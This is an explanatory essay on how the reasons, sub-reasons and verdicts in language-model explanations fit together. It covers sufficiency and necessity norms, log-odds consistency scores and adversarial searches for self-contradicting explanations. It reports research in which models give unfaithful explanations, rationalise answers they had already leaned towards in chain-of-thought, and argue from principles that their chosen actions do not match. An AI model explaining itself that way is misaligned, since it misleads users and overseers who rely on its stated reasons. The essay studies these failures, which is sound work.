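# Internal consistency of language-model explanations: how reasons, sub-reasons and verdicts fit together

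## What an explanation commits a model to

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Organisations also use these models to make decisions, such as flagging comments for a website's moderators, choosing an answer to a medical question or scoring an essay. A model can also give reasons for its decision, usually as a short list. Those reasons are claims with implications, which a researcher can test by asking the model further questions, such as whether the reasons together justify the decision or whether one of them would have been enough. Internal consistency is agreement among a model's own decisions, reasons and further grounds, whether or not any of them is correct.

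Consider an invented comment under an article about a factory's new timetable:

> Another brilliant idea from the night shift. Maybe leave the thinking to people who are awake.

A moderator asks a model whether the comment is toxic, the usual word in content moderation for language that is rude, hateful or otherwise harmful. The model answers that it is, and lists three reasons:

1. The comment insults the intelligence of the night-shift workers.
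   - "People who are awake" implies that these workers cannot think clearly.
2. It ridicules their idea through sarcasm.
3. It tells them to keep out of the discussion.

"Toxic" is the *verdict*, the decision that the explanation has to justify. In other tasks the verdict might be "the answer is B" or a score, and some papers call it the "stance". The three numbered statements are *reasons*. The indented line is a *sub-reason*, which supports reason 1 and bears on the verdict only through reason 1. Students of argument call this pattern serial argumentation. ICAR's *Convergent — Linked — Serial* describes it as the conclusion of one argument serving as a ground in the next.

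A verdict and the reasons given for it form an argument in the philosophical sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) defines an argument as a structure in which premises support a conclusion. The support can be strict, meaning that true premises guarantee a true conclusion, or looser, meaning that the premises make the conclusion more probable or more acceptable. Verdicts about toxicity need the looser kind, because nobody can strictly deduce that a sentence is rude. Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, therefore take their standards from informal logic, the branch of philosophy that judges everyday arguments by whether their premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient. The encyclopedia also reports a widespread view that argument belongs to public language and reasoning to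 private thought. A researcher can therefore examine a model's explanation as an argument without first settling what went on inside the model.

### The relations between reasons and verdict

Asserting one claim commits a speaker to others, which *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls epistemic obligations. Someone who says that Paris is the capital of France, for example, cannot coherently deny that Paris is a city in France. The paper applies this idea to models across separate questions. A model that names Paris as the capital of France must also pick France when a trivia quiz asks whether Paris is in France, Portugal or Venezuela. An explanation creates similar obligations, five of which are worth distinguishing.

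The most basic commitment is *support*, which means that each reason has to count in favour of the verdict. "The comment concerns a factory" is true of the example but does not make it toxic. A reason that would equally support the opposite verdict also fails, even if it sounds sensible.

*Joint sufficiency* means that the listed reasons, taken together, are enough to justify the verdict. This is a weaker requirement than completeness, because the original three reasons could still be enough even if someone found a fourth fault in the comment, such as that it stereotypes shift workers in general.

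*Individual sufficiency* is the same property applied to a single reason. If the website forbids any insult to a person's intelligence, Reason 1 justifies the verdict on its own. Reason 2 probably does not, because many sarcastic comments are harmless.

A reason is *necessary* if the remaining reasons do not justify the verdict without it. Suppose an explanation gives three reasons, and reason 1 is sufficient alone. Then reasons 1 and 3 are sufficient together, so reason 2 is not necessary. A model that treats reason 1 as sufficient alone and reason 2 as necessary therefore contradicts itself. This inference assumes that adding reason 3 to reason 1 does not weaken the case. An extra premise never invalidates a valid deductive argument, but it can weaken an everyday one. The assumption is safe here because both reasons support the same verdict.

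The last condition is the *absence of contradiction*, both among the reasons and between the levels. If the sub-reason had read "'awake' merely describes who is on duty", it would have contradicted the reason it was meant to support, that the comment insults the workers. This condition is easy to meet. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) points out that a model can avoid contradiction by abstaining. If a researcher asks whether the comment insults the workers and then whether it spares them, a model that replies "unclear" both times has not contradicted itself, but it has not explained anything either.

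A bare list of reasons does not show which of these relations its writer intended. Philosophers distinguish *linked* premises, which work together, from *convergent* ones, each of which counts separately. Hitchcock (2014), in *The Linked-Convergent Distinction*, gives as a linked case the argument that Mars has no life because its atmosphere is in a stable equilibrium, and it would not be if Mars had life. Neither premise supports the conclusion without the other. An argument against capital punishment that cites cruelty, the risk of executing the innocent and the lack of extra deterrence is convergent, so a reader who rejects one reason can still weigh the rest. Convergent reasons need not be individually sufficient, since each may add some weight while only the total is enough. Hitchcock also warns that for some arguments there may be no fact of the matter about which kind they are. The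 three reasons against the night-shift comment look convergent, but whether each is sufficient depends on the website's threshold for toxicity, which the list does not include.

### Follow-up probes

To find out how a model treats its own list of reasons, researchers use a *follow-up probe*, a new prompt that shows the model its reasons or asks about them. To test toxicity explanations, Mothilal and colleagues used a first prompt to ask the model for a decision on a comment, followed by a numbered list of reasons that had to be non-redundant and jointly sufficient. Software split the reply into verdict and reasons. In a second prompt, they showed the model the comment again with some or all of the reasons and asked whether the verdict needed any additional reason to justify it.

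The relation that the second prompt tests depends on which reasons the researcher includes. If the prompt includes all three, the reply "no, nothing more is required" supports the claim that they are jointly sufficient. If it includes only reason 1, the same reply supports the claim that reason 1 is sufficient on its own. If it includes reasons 1 and 3 but not 2, the reply means that reason 2 was not necessary.

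The second prompt starts a fresh conversation, so the model has no memory of the first. Mothilal and colleagues chose this arrangement to keep the instructions simple and to isolate each condition from the others. It also prevents the model from merely continuing its earlier text. The probe presents the comment as toxic from the outset, so a model that asks for more reasons is judging the list without questioning the verdict. The probe also doesn't tell the model that the reasons are its own, so a model that rejects them is rejecting the argument on its merits.

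*Self-CTRL* (2026) compares contexts in a similar way, but it studies conduct. One prompt asks the model how it handles requests involving discrimination, another makes such a request, and the description is consistent only if the behaviour matches it. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) expresses the general idea as a formula. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be two related prompts and *y*₁ and *y*₂ the model's replies. A consistency function φ(*x*₁, *y*₁, *x*₂, *y*₂) returns a score, for example 0 if the replies fit together and −1 if they clash. Each reply may look coherent on its own, so a clash can be visible only when the two are compared. The average of φ over many pairs measures how consistent the model is. With these scores, an average of −0.3 means that three pairs in ten clash.

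The formula uses only the model's first and second replies, so the researcher need not know whether the night-shift comment is "really" toxic or have someone write a reference explanation for comparison. This is a considerable advantage for toxicity, because people disagree about what counts as toxic and often cannot tie their view to particular words. For that reason, Mothilal and colleagues do not treat human labels as a gold standard. The method still requires outside judgement, because somebody has to decide which relations a given kind of verdict requires, for instance that a single insult is enough to make a comment toxic. A reader who rejects that rule will not see an inconsistency where the researcher does.

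### Correctness, plausibility, faithfulness and repeated answers

Internal consistency is easy to mistake for other good qualities of an explanation, most obviously correctness. A model that calls the comment "See you on the night shift" toxic because it threatens the reader, and upholds that reason in every probe, is consistent but wrong. Agreement between different models is not a reliable sign of correctness either. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) gave five models the same written-out reasoning for medical calculations, after removing any explicit statement of the answer. Agreement between the models rose from 25% to as much as 66%, but some of the added agreement was on wrong answers.

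Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, define a plausible explanation as one that is coherent with human reasoning and understanding. They argue that models easily produce such explanations because they are trained on vast amounts of human writing and then on human feedback. A moderator may find all three reasons against the night-shift comment convincing, while the model, when shown them again, answers that they do not justify the verdict. Conversely, a model might call the comment toxic because it has two sentences, and consistently answer that this absurd reason justifies the verdict.

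An explanation has *faithfulness* if it accurately represents the reasoning that produced the verdict. Imagine that a model flags any comment containing "night shift" because the phrase appeared by chance in many abusive posts in its training data. If the model cites the insult as its reason and upholds that reason in every probe, its explanation is consistent but unfaithful. This can happen because a model may arrive at its prediction by one process and its explanation by another, as Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) observe in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) acknowledges that its own tests cannot rule this out, since a model whose behaviour matches its explanation may still have reached the answer by a different internal path. That paper uses "self-consistency"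 for the match between behaviour and explanation, whereas Pres and colleagues use it for almost any required relation between replies.

Elsewhere, "self-consistency" refers to a technique that samples several answers to one question and keeps the most common. Internal consistency differs from this, and also from giving the same answer on repeated sampling. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so one prompt can produce different replies. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) therefore treats a model as a mixture of views, each with its own probability, rather than a single coherent view. A model might answer "toxic" in all ten runs but reject its three reasons as insufficient after each one. Another might answer "toxic" seven times and "not toxic" three times, and uphold its reasons each time. Stable answers do not guarantee faithful explanations either. In *A Positive Case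 for Faithfulness* (2026), instability in the model's answers accounted for only 5–15% of the unfaithful explanations.

### Token probability and log-odds

The randomness comes from the way a model writes. Before each *token* (a word or piece of a word), the model computes a probability for every token it could write next, and the software then draws one according to those probabilities. Researchers who can read these probabilities learn more than they would from the reply alone, since two models may both answer "toxic" when one gave that word a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.55.

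The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the words before it. For example, a sentence of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.36. Each additional token multiplies the total by a number no greater than 1, so long sentences tend to score lower than short ones, regardless of content. Researchers usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

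For a choice between two verdicts, it is more convenient to use the *log-odds*, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the two verdicts' probabilities. Suppose a model reads the night-shift comment and gives "toxic" a probability of 0.6 and "not toxic" 0.4. The log-odds are ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Zero would mean an even split, and a negative value would mean that "not toxic" was more likely. The researcher then adds reason 1 to the prompt, and the probabilities move to 0.9 and 0.1. The log-odds rise to about 2.20, and the difference, 1.79, measures how far the reason pushed the model towards its verdict. If the log-odds had fallen, the reason would have counted against the verdict it was supposed to support.

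Subtracting the plain probabilities would be cruder. A move from 0.50 to 0.59 and a move from 0.90 to 0.99 both add nine percentage points, but the second cuts the remaining doubt to a tenth of what it was. The log-odds rise by 0.36 in the first case and by 2.40 in the second. Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, base their measure of support on this before-and-after difference, partly because the probability of a verdict can be computed more reliably than that of a whole written explanation.

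The method requires access to the model's probabilities, but these do not have to be *calibrated*. A model is calibrated if, for example, it is right nine times in ten when it assigns 0.9 to its answers. Even if a model is badly overconfident, researchers can still see whether a reason raised or lowered the probability it gives the verdict. Where a company releases only the text of its model's replies, researchers have to judge consistency from the words.

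## Whether a reason supports its verdict rather than the opposite one

A reason does not support a verdict if it fits the opposite verdict equally well. For example, "The comment gives an opinion about other people's work" sounds relevant to whether the night-shift comment is toxic, but a model could cite it just as easily for "not toxic". Readers who see only one explanation often miss this fault, so researchers compare two explanations from the same model or test one explanation against both verdicts.

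### Contradictory explanations

*Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* (Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues, 2019) describes an early search for contradictory explanations. It gives the example of a model that answers questions about a photograph. When asked whether the picture shows an animal, the model answers yes, because there is a dog in it. When asked whether it shows a husky, the model answers no, because there is no dog in it. Each explanation supports its own answer, so the contradiction is visible only when the two are read together.

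Camburu and colleagues built an automatic search for such pairs. Their target was a model for natural language inference, a task in which the model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The model also explained each decision. The search had four steps:

1. Train a second model to work backwards, from a premise and an explanation to a hypothesis that would produce that explanation.
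2. Take an explanation that the target model has written and turn it into a contradictory one, for example by deleting "not".
3. Have the second model propose a hypothesis that should produce the contradictory explanation.
4. Give that hypothesis to the target model with the original premise, and check whether it writes the contradictory explanation word for word.

One premise described a man snowboarding in midair. The target model classified the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow" as entailed, with the explanation that snowboarding is done outside. When the search supplied the hypothesis "The guy is outside", the model classified it as contradicted by the same premise, with the explanation that snowboarding is not done outside.

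The search produced 540 distinct contradictory pairs from 9,824 test items. Of 100 pairs checked by hand, 82 used realistic hypotheses, which suggests about 443 realistic pairs in total, a success rate of 4.51%. Camburu and colleagues also searched by hand in three experiments and found no contradictions. The model would probably contradict itself less often in ordinary use, where nobody is choosing questions to provoke it. But the automatic search missed every contradiction not phrased in the expected words.

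*KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!* (Jang, Majumder and colleagues, 2023) improved the second step with ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts and relations between words. Its rules could also add a "not", replace an adjective with its antonym or swap the last noun for an unrelated one. On an explanation-writing model called WT5-base, the older search took ten days and succeeded on 2.19% of the inference items, while the new one took 40 minutes and succeeded on 12.88%. More convincing explanations were not always more consistent. On commonsense questions, human raters scored WT5-base's explanations 0.55 out of 1 and those of another model, CAGE, 0.43, yet the search succeeded more often against WT5-base (0.95% of items against 0.42%).

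Jang and colleagues also tried to remedy this by adding relevant facts from ConceptNet to the model's input. This protected 58% of the items on which the search had succeeded. However, the original models had not failed on about a fifth of the items that were inconsistent after this change.

A contradictory pair of explanations shows that something went wrong, but not where. According to Camburu and colleagues, either at least one explanation misdescribes how the model decided, or the model decided badly in at least one case. In the photograph example, the model might have detected the dog when answering the first question and missed it when answering the second. Both explanations would then be faithful, and the error would be in the model's perception.

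The problem persisted in larger models. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested 15 leading models on pairs of yes-or-no comparisons. One pair might be "Is the Danube longer than the Rhine?" and "Is the Rhine longer than the Danube?", so answering "yes" to both is a contradiction. The models often leaned towards one answer and wrote reasoning to justify it. The paper finds several lines of evidence for rationalisation, though it also considers the possibility that a model recalls different facts each time.

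### Explanations that do not lead to the answer

In all these pairs, each explanation may fully support its own verdict. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, looked at single explanations. They called an explanation consistent if a human reader would think the answer followed from it, and factual if it matched the text given to the model. In one inconsistent explanation, the model wrote that George Atzerodt was born in 1835 and Andrew Johnson in 1808, then concluded that Atzerodt was older.

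The order in which the model InstructGPT wrote its answer and explanation made a large difference to consistency, though not always in the same direction. On simple artificial questions, 64.8% of its explanations were consistent when it explained first and 95.2% when it answered first. On harder questions about encyclopedia text, the pattern reversed, with 91.2% consistent when it explained first and 82.0% when it answered first.

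Consistent explanations often accompanied wrong answers. In the answer-first version of the artificial test, 95.2% of explanations were consistent, but only 54.8% of answers were correct. An explanation's factuality was a much better indicator of whether the answer was correct, matching correctness in 89.6% of cases, compared with 57.2% for consistency.

Later work on hate speech reports similarly high agreement between explanations and verdicts. In *SMARTER* (2025), researchers trained two models to label posts and explain the labels, then asked GPT-4o-mini whether each explanation entailed its label. It answered yes for 96.4% to 99.6% of explanations across three datasets. One of the researchers independently labelled 150 samples and almost always agreed with it. But GPT-4o-mini saw each explanation with only one label, so the test doesn't show whether the explanation would have fit the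 opposite label just as well.

### Measuring support with log-odds

Zhao and Daumé asked GPT-4 to explain why a hotel review was truthful and, separately, why it was deceptive. Both explanations cited the reviewer's heavy use of positive language. A reader might be satisfied by either explanation, but couldn't use this reason to determine whether the review is genuine.

Their measure of prediction-explanation consistency, or PEX, is the change in the log-odds of the verdict when the explanation is added to the model's input. Statisticians call this change the *weight of evidence*, and *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) had already applied it to machine-learning models. If a fever doubles the odds that a patient has flu, its weight is ln 2, or about 0.69, however common flu is that month.

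For a question *q*, a verdict *a* and an explanation *e*, the PEX score is:

*C*(*e*) = ln [P(*a* | *q*, *e*) / P(not *a* | *q*, *e*)] − ln [P(*a* | *q*) / P(not *a* | *q*)]

P(*a* | *q*) is the probability that the model gives verdict *a* when it sees only question *q*, and P(*a* | *q*, *e*) is the probability that it gives the same verdict when explanation *e* follows the question as an "analysis". In the hotel example, *a* might be "truthful" and *e* might be the remark about positive language.

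Bayes' rule gives a second way to calculate the same number, by measuring how much more likely the model is to write this explanation when told that the review is truthful than when told that it is deceptive. The remark about positive language would be about equally likely in both cases, so its score would be close to zero. Zhao and Daumé used the first version in their experiments. The two versions need not agree exactly for a real language model, because they use different prompts and the wording of each prompt affects the result.

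Zhao and Daumé tested three open models, Mistral, Llama-2 and Yi-1.5, with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The models had to tell truthful reviews from deceptive ones, using 1,600 hotel reviews from TripAdvisor and 2,000 product reviews from Amazon. At first the models did little better than guessing, so the researchers trained them on labelled reviews until they reached F1 scores of 94% on the hotel reviews and 93% on the product reviews. F1 balances missed cases against false alarms. The researchers then showed each model one example of an explanation written by GPT-4 and asked the model to explain its own verdicts.

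Explanations that scored below 0 counted as inconsistent. These made up 85.6% of Mistral's explanations, 75.4% of Llama-2's and 61.7% of Yi-1.5's, which gives the paper's headline range of 62% to 86%. Explanations counted as consistent only if they scored above 2, which means multiplying the odds by about 7.4, so scores between 0 and 2 fell into neither group. The threshold of 2 comes from the statistician I. J. Good. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues cite it as a rule of thumb for deciding which pieces of evidence are large enough to display, so it is a convention and not a tested boundary between good and bad explanations.

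One low-scoring explanation suggests how such a mismatch can arise. Mistral called a hotel review truthful, giving as one reason that the reviewer recommended another hotel, and the explanation scored −2.7. Zhao and Daumé point out that the models often associate such recommendations with deceptive reviews. But the worked example in the prompt gave almost the same reason for calling a review truthful, so Mistral may have copied it while basing its verdict on cues learned from the labelled reviews. The models were trained to identify deceptive reviews but not to explain their verdicts, so inconsistency might be less common on a task that a model can already do without such training.

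*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) compares the words that an explanation cites with the words that a simple, transparent classifier relies on for the same task. Explanations of correct predictions cited more words that supported the prediction, and fewer that counted against it, than explanations of wrong ones. This suggests that the content of explanations follows the evidence to some extent, but it does not show that the language model itself relied on those words.

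### How to read a negative score

The cut-off at zero is strict. Suppose a model gives a 99% probability that a review is truthful, and 98% once its own explanation is included in the input. The log-odds fall from 4.595 to 3.892, a score of about −0.70, so the explanation counts as inconsistent even though the verdict is still very likely. This is partly fair, because the explanation was supposed to lower the probability of the opposite verdict and instead doubled it from 1% to 2%. But a reader told that the explanation "opposed" the verdict would expect a much larger drop in confidence.

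Zhao and Daumé don't report how confident the models were beforehand or how often an explanation reversed the verdict, so readers can't tell how many of the inconsistent explanations were as harmless as this one. The average scores do suggest that not all the drops were small. Mistral's explanations averaged −5.6 on the hotel reviews, which corresponds to dividing the odds of the verdict by about 270.

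Even a drop of that size may not change the verdict. A model that starts at 99% confidence would end at about 27% and switch, but one that starts at 99.99% would still be 97% sure. The second case is plausible here because the models were trained on the same thousand or so labelled reviews 20 times, and training of that kind often produces extreme confidence. The headline rate is therefore good evidence that most explanations failed to strengthen the verdict, but much weaker evidence that the models would have changed it.

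Another possibility is that the extra text lowers confidence regardless of its content. The models had learned to give a verdict straight after the review, but the scoring prompt placed a paragraph of analysis in between. Mistral's results fit this explanation. When Zhao and Daumé sampled many explanations for each hotel review and took the highest-scoring one, the scores averaged −2.1 for Mistral and 4.4 for Llama-2. Inserting an irrelevant paragraph would have shown how much of the drop came from the interruption alone, but the paper doesn't report this test.

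The scores also depend on the wording of the scoring prompt. Zhao and Daumé tried three versions and compared their rankings of the explanations using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. They estimated correlations from roughly 0.27 to 0.56 and describe the scores as relatively robust. But at 0.27, two wordings put only about 64% of pairs of explanations in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation also doesn't show whether the same explanations scored below zero under each wording.

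These doubts affect what we can infer about faithfulness from the score. Zhao and Daumé treat consistency as necessary for faithfulness. They argue that an explanation cannot support both "truthful" and "deceptive" if it truly describes why the model chose one over the other. This argument is persuasive for the remark about positive language, but less so for an explanation that scores −0.70 with one wording of the prompt and might score above zero with another.

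### Training models to give supporting reasons

Zhao and Daumé next used the scores as a training signal. For each review, they sampled 80 explanations and paired some of the highest-scoring with some of the lowest-scoring. They then applied direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to write the preferred text in each pair and less likely to write the other. The average score rose for every model on both datasets.

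Zhao and Daumé then tested whether the new explanations were also more faithful. They trained "student" models to imitate the verdicts of the original "teacher". Each student saw only 10 or 20 reviews with the teacher's verdicts and explanations, then had to predict the teacher's verdicts on new reviews without explanations. A faithful explanation reveals how the teacher decides, which should make the teacher easier to imitate.

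| Reviews | Model | Average PEX score, before → after training | Student F1 with no explanations | Student F1 with explanations, before → after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TripAdvisor | Mistral | −5.6 → −0.5 | 55.5 | 66.2 → 69.8 |
| TripAdvisor | Llama-2 | −3.9 → 2.7 | 59.6 | 58.3 → 63.4 |
| TripAdvisor | Yi-1.5 | 1.3 → 5.1 | 63.0 | 66.0 → 70.9 |
| Amazon | Mistral | −6.5 → −3.7 | 83.2 | 85.2 → 86.7 |
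| Amazon | Llama-2 | −4.4 → −1.8 | 88.6 | 89.2 → 91.6 |
| Amazon | Yi-1.5 | −1.7 → 0.1 | 67.8 | 75.5 → 85.2 |

The paper reports that consistency improved by 43.1% to 292.3%. These percentages divide each gain by the size of the starting average, which makes them hard to interpret on a scale that passes through zero. The 292.3% is for Yi-1.5 on the hotel reviews, where the score rose by 3.8 points from a starting point of only 1.3. Llama-2 gained more on the same reviews, 6.6 points, but its percentage was smaller because it started further from zero. The 43.1% is for Mistral on the Amazon reviews, where the average explanation still counted against its verdict after training. Only two of the six averages ended above 2.

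Part of the gain may come from how the explanations begin. In both of the before-and-after examples the paper prints, the explanation from after training opens by stating the verdict, for instance with "The review is truthful for the following reasons", while the one from before training starts with the first reason. A model given an explanation that states the verdict will probably assign that verdict a higher probability, however weak the reasons that follow. Scoring the explanations again without their opening sentences would separate the effect of stating the verdict from the effect of the reasons.

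The paper reports that faithfulness improved by 1.5% to 9.7%. These figures are differences between the students' F1 scores, so they are percentage points. The students did better in all six comparisons. On the hotel reviews, Llama-2's students had imitated it slightly better without explanations than with the explanations it gave before the preference training. The students that saw only ten examples contributed most to the largest gain, 9.7 points. Their scores varied widely between runs, with 95% margins of about 12 points before the preference training and 8 after it.

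Imitation is also an indirect test of whether an explanation describes the teacher's reasoning. The teachers were right about 94% of the time, so a student that learned from an explanation how to recognise deceptive reviews would get better at predicting the teacher's verdicts, even if the teacher had used different clues. The result shows that the explanations became more useful to the students, but not that they became more accurate accounts of the teacher's reasoning.

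### Premises that entail both a claim and its negation

PEX compares the two verdicts using the model's probabilities. *Coherence Under Commitment* instead asked about both directly in 204 logic problems, each with premises, a claim and the claim's negation. One prompt asked whether the premises entailed the claim, and another asked whether they entailed the negation. The premises came from the test set rather than the model, so the experiment tested whether a model can tell which of two opposite conclusions a set of reasons supports, which is a prerequisite for giving good reasons.

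For each prompt, the researchers divided the probability of YES by the combined probability of YES and NO. Premises that do not contradict each other cannot entail both a claim and its negation, so the YES probabilities for the two should not add up to more than 1. If a model gives 0.8 to the claim and 0.7 to its negation, the sum exceeds 1 by 0.5.

TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, exceeded the limit on every problem, and its two probabilities added up to 1.70 on average. Phi-2, with 2.7 billion, exceeded it on 78.9% of problems, but by only 0.195 on average across all problems. As with PEX, the rate alone doesn't distinguish a slight excess from a flat contradiction. Qwen2.5-3B exceeded the limit on only 6.4% of problems, but its rate was low mostly because it answered NO to both questions. It took a definite position on only 7.4% of problems, or about 15.

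The paper treats answering NO to both a claim and its negation as evasion, which is only partly fair. Its prompt defined NO as "not logically entailed", and in 62 of the 204 problems the premises entailed neither, so NO to both was correct. For example, the premises that some students study every night and that Maria is a student entail neither that Maria studies every night nor that she doesn't. But Qwen2.5-3B also failed to give a definite answer on more than nine in ten of the problems that had one, so most of its NO-to-both answers were mistakes.

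Some of the paper's figures contradict each other. For Llama-3.2-1B, it reports that the two probabilities summed to more than 1 on 82.1% of problems, with an average excess of 0.284 across all problems. The average sum must then be at least 1.105, but the paper gives 0.841. The broad contrast between TinyLlama and Qwen2.5-3B is too large for such errors to explain. All the models are small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and far weaker than the leading models of 2026.

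A test of a model's explanations should ask whether the reasons support the opposite verdict too. If a model answers yes when asked whether three reasons justify calling a comment toxic, that answer means little unless the model also answers no when asked whether they justify calling the comment harmless. TinyLlama, for example, would probably have answered yes to both questions.

### Moral arguments and the actions they accompany

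In a moral dilemma, the verdict is a choice of action, and the reasons are a moral argument for it. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined whether the two match. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including the Heinz dilemma, which asks whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. They wrote each dilemma in three prompt styles, collected three replies to each prompt, and analyzed more than 600 replies in total.

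Another language model then graded the moral argument in each reply on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six-stage scale, which runs from fear of punishment (stage 1) through respect for social rules (stage 4) to universal ethical principles (stage 6). The models argued at stage 5 or 6 in 86% of replies, whereas most human adults argue at stage 4 or below. Overall, the stage of the argument was strongly associated with the chosen action (Cramér's V was 0.61, where 0 is no association and 1 is a perfect one).

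Some models departed from this pattern by arguing from high principles while choosing actions that Kasat and colleagues considered more typical of stages 3 and 4, a mismatch they call "moral decoupling". The mismatch was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B, two large models trained specifically for reasoning. Because it appeared with all three styles of prompt, Kasat and colleagues attribute it to training that shapes how a model talks about morality separately from how it decides.

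Whether decoupling is an inconsistency depends on how one classifies the actions. Kasat and colleagues recorded each choice as breaking a rule or following one, and expected principled arguments to go with breaking rules. That expectation fits the Heinz dilemma, where the principle of saving a life conflicts with the law against theft. It fits much less well when a doctor must decide whether to tell a patient the truth, because respect for the patient is a principled reason to follow the rule. The choice depended more on the dilemma than on the model, since nearly all the models followed the rule in the doctor's case and nearly all broke the rule in the dilemmas about a runaway trolley, stolen food and a broken promise.

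The paper is also unclear about how many low-stage arguments there were to compare. In its overall distribution, 14% of replies are at stage 4 or below, but its breakdown by model shows almost none, apart from a few at stage 4 from Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4o.

A Kohlberg stage describes the kind of argument a model makes, and arguments of the same kind can favour opposite actions. For example, an appeal to human dignity can be used to defend either Heinz's theft or the pharmacist's rights. To establish that a justification fails to support the choice, a researcher would have to show the model the justification without the choice and ask it which action the justification favours.

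## When each reason must be enough, and when every reason is needed

A reason can support the right verdict and still be too weak to justify it. Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair, who helped found informal logic in the 1970s, introduced three criteria for premises that treat relevance and sufficiency separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* defines a premise as acceptable if it is true or otherwise reasonable, and relevant if it gives the conclusion any support. Premises are sufficient if they give enough support to warrant accepting the conclusion, even if only as likely or plausible. "The comment is sarcastic" is true of the night-shift comment, and relevant because sarcasm is often hostile, but it may not be sufficient. Blair has since argued, in *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today*, that the criteria still have a place, though in much-modified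 roles.

The criteria apply to an argument's premises as a group, so they don't settle whether each premise must be sufficient alone. Mothilal and colleagues add a norm that depends on the verdict. If a model calls a comment toxic, each of its reasons must be enough by itself. If it calls the comment non-toxic, every reason must be necessary. They don't test acceptability, but assume that some audience would accept the model's premises and examine only how the reasons relate to the verdict. The models they tested mostly failed to meet this norm, which is evidence of inconsistency only if the norm is correct.

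### The argument for the norm

The argument for "toxic" has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Each reason identifies a harm in the comment, such as an insult or a threat.
2. A single harm is enough to make a comment toxic.
3. Therefore, each reason justifies the verdict on its own.

The argument for "non-toxic" needs three premises:

1. Each reason rules out a harm that the comment might have contained.
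2. A comment is non-toxic only if it contains no harm at all.
3. No other reason on the list rules out the same harm.
4. Therefore, if any reason is missing, one possible harm remains and the verdict is not justified.

Mothilal and colleagues argue that a single harm is enough to make a comment toxic, because if several were required, a comment whose only harm was swearing at somebody would count as non-toxic. Their argument fails without the premise about overlapping reasons, which they don't state.

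Both arguments rest on the same definition of toxicity. Let *H*₁, *H*₂ and *H*₃ stand for three possible harms, and *T* for "the comment is toxic". Then:

*T* = *H*₁ or *H*₂ or *H*₃

not *T* = not *H*₁ and not *H*₂ and not *H*₃

In logic, *x* is sufficient for *y* if *x* implies *y*, and necessary for *y* if *y* implies *x* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021, *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*). By the definition above, *H*₁ implies *T*, so an insult is sufficient for toxicity. It follows that "not *T*" implies "not *H*₁", so the absence of insults is necessary for a comment to be non-toxic.

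However, a necessary condition is not always a necessary reason. Suppose a model calls a comment non-toxic because the comment says nothing about any person and because it insults nobody. Insulting nobody is a necessary condition for being non-toxic, but the model can leave that reason out without weakening the explanation, since a comment that says nothing about any person cannot insult one. The argument therefore needs its premise about overlap.

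The definition also makes "non-toxic" very hard to justify, because the list of harms has to be complete. Three denials might cover insults, threats and slurs but leave out sexual harassment. Mothilal and colleagues limit the list to harms that are pertinent to the comment, which is sensible, since an explanation of why a remark about a timetable is non-toxic doesn't need to rule out sexual harassment. But judgements about what is pertinent can differ, so a model's request for an additional reason may only reflect a longer list of pertinent harms.

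ICAR's *Linked Argumentation* reports the philosopher Douglas Walton's point that one false premise is enough to refute a linked argument, whereas a critic of a convergent argument has to test each reason separately. If the norm is right, someone challenging a "toxic" verdict would have to refute every reason for it, while someone challenging "non-toxic" would need to find only one harm.

### Weak signs that add up

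The claim that a single harm is enough is convincing for a death threat, but less so for sarcasm, a dismissive tone or a mocking nickname, which a moderator might tolerate separately but not together. Informal logicians call an argument *conductive* if it combines several reasons that together warrant the conclusion, though none is decisive alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a murder case in which the evidence is a witness's claim that the accused pulled the trigger, a bullet from his gun, and an email in which he wrote that he would "get" the victim, each of which suggests guilt without proving it.

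The same can happen with toxicity. Suppose a website removes comments that are at least 90% likely to be toxic. A moderator initially gives a comment a 50% chance of being toxic, then notices three independent signs of hostility, each of which multiplies the odds by 2.5. One sign raises the probability to 71%, two raise it to 86% and three to 94%. No sign is sufficient alone and all three are necessary, which is the reverse of the norm for "toxic". If the moderator finds a fourth sign of the same strength, any three are enough, so no single sign is sufficient or necessary.

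Mothilal and colleagues respond to such worries by arguing that the threshold for "toxic" should be low as a safety precaution. They accept that toxicity comes in degrees, but argue that a single toxic element can still cause harm. With a threshold of 70%, each sign in this example would be individually sufficient. But if the probabilities are accurate, 29% of the comments that show only one such sign are harmless, and the website would remove those too. Whether to accept those removals is a policy question, and a model that applies the 90% threshold is not reasoning badly.

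Their argument about swearing is also too weak, because it shows only that some harms should be sufficient alone, not that all of them should. For example, a website could remove every comment that contains a slur, but remove sarcastic comments only if they also attack somebody personally.
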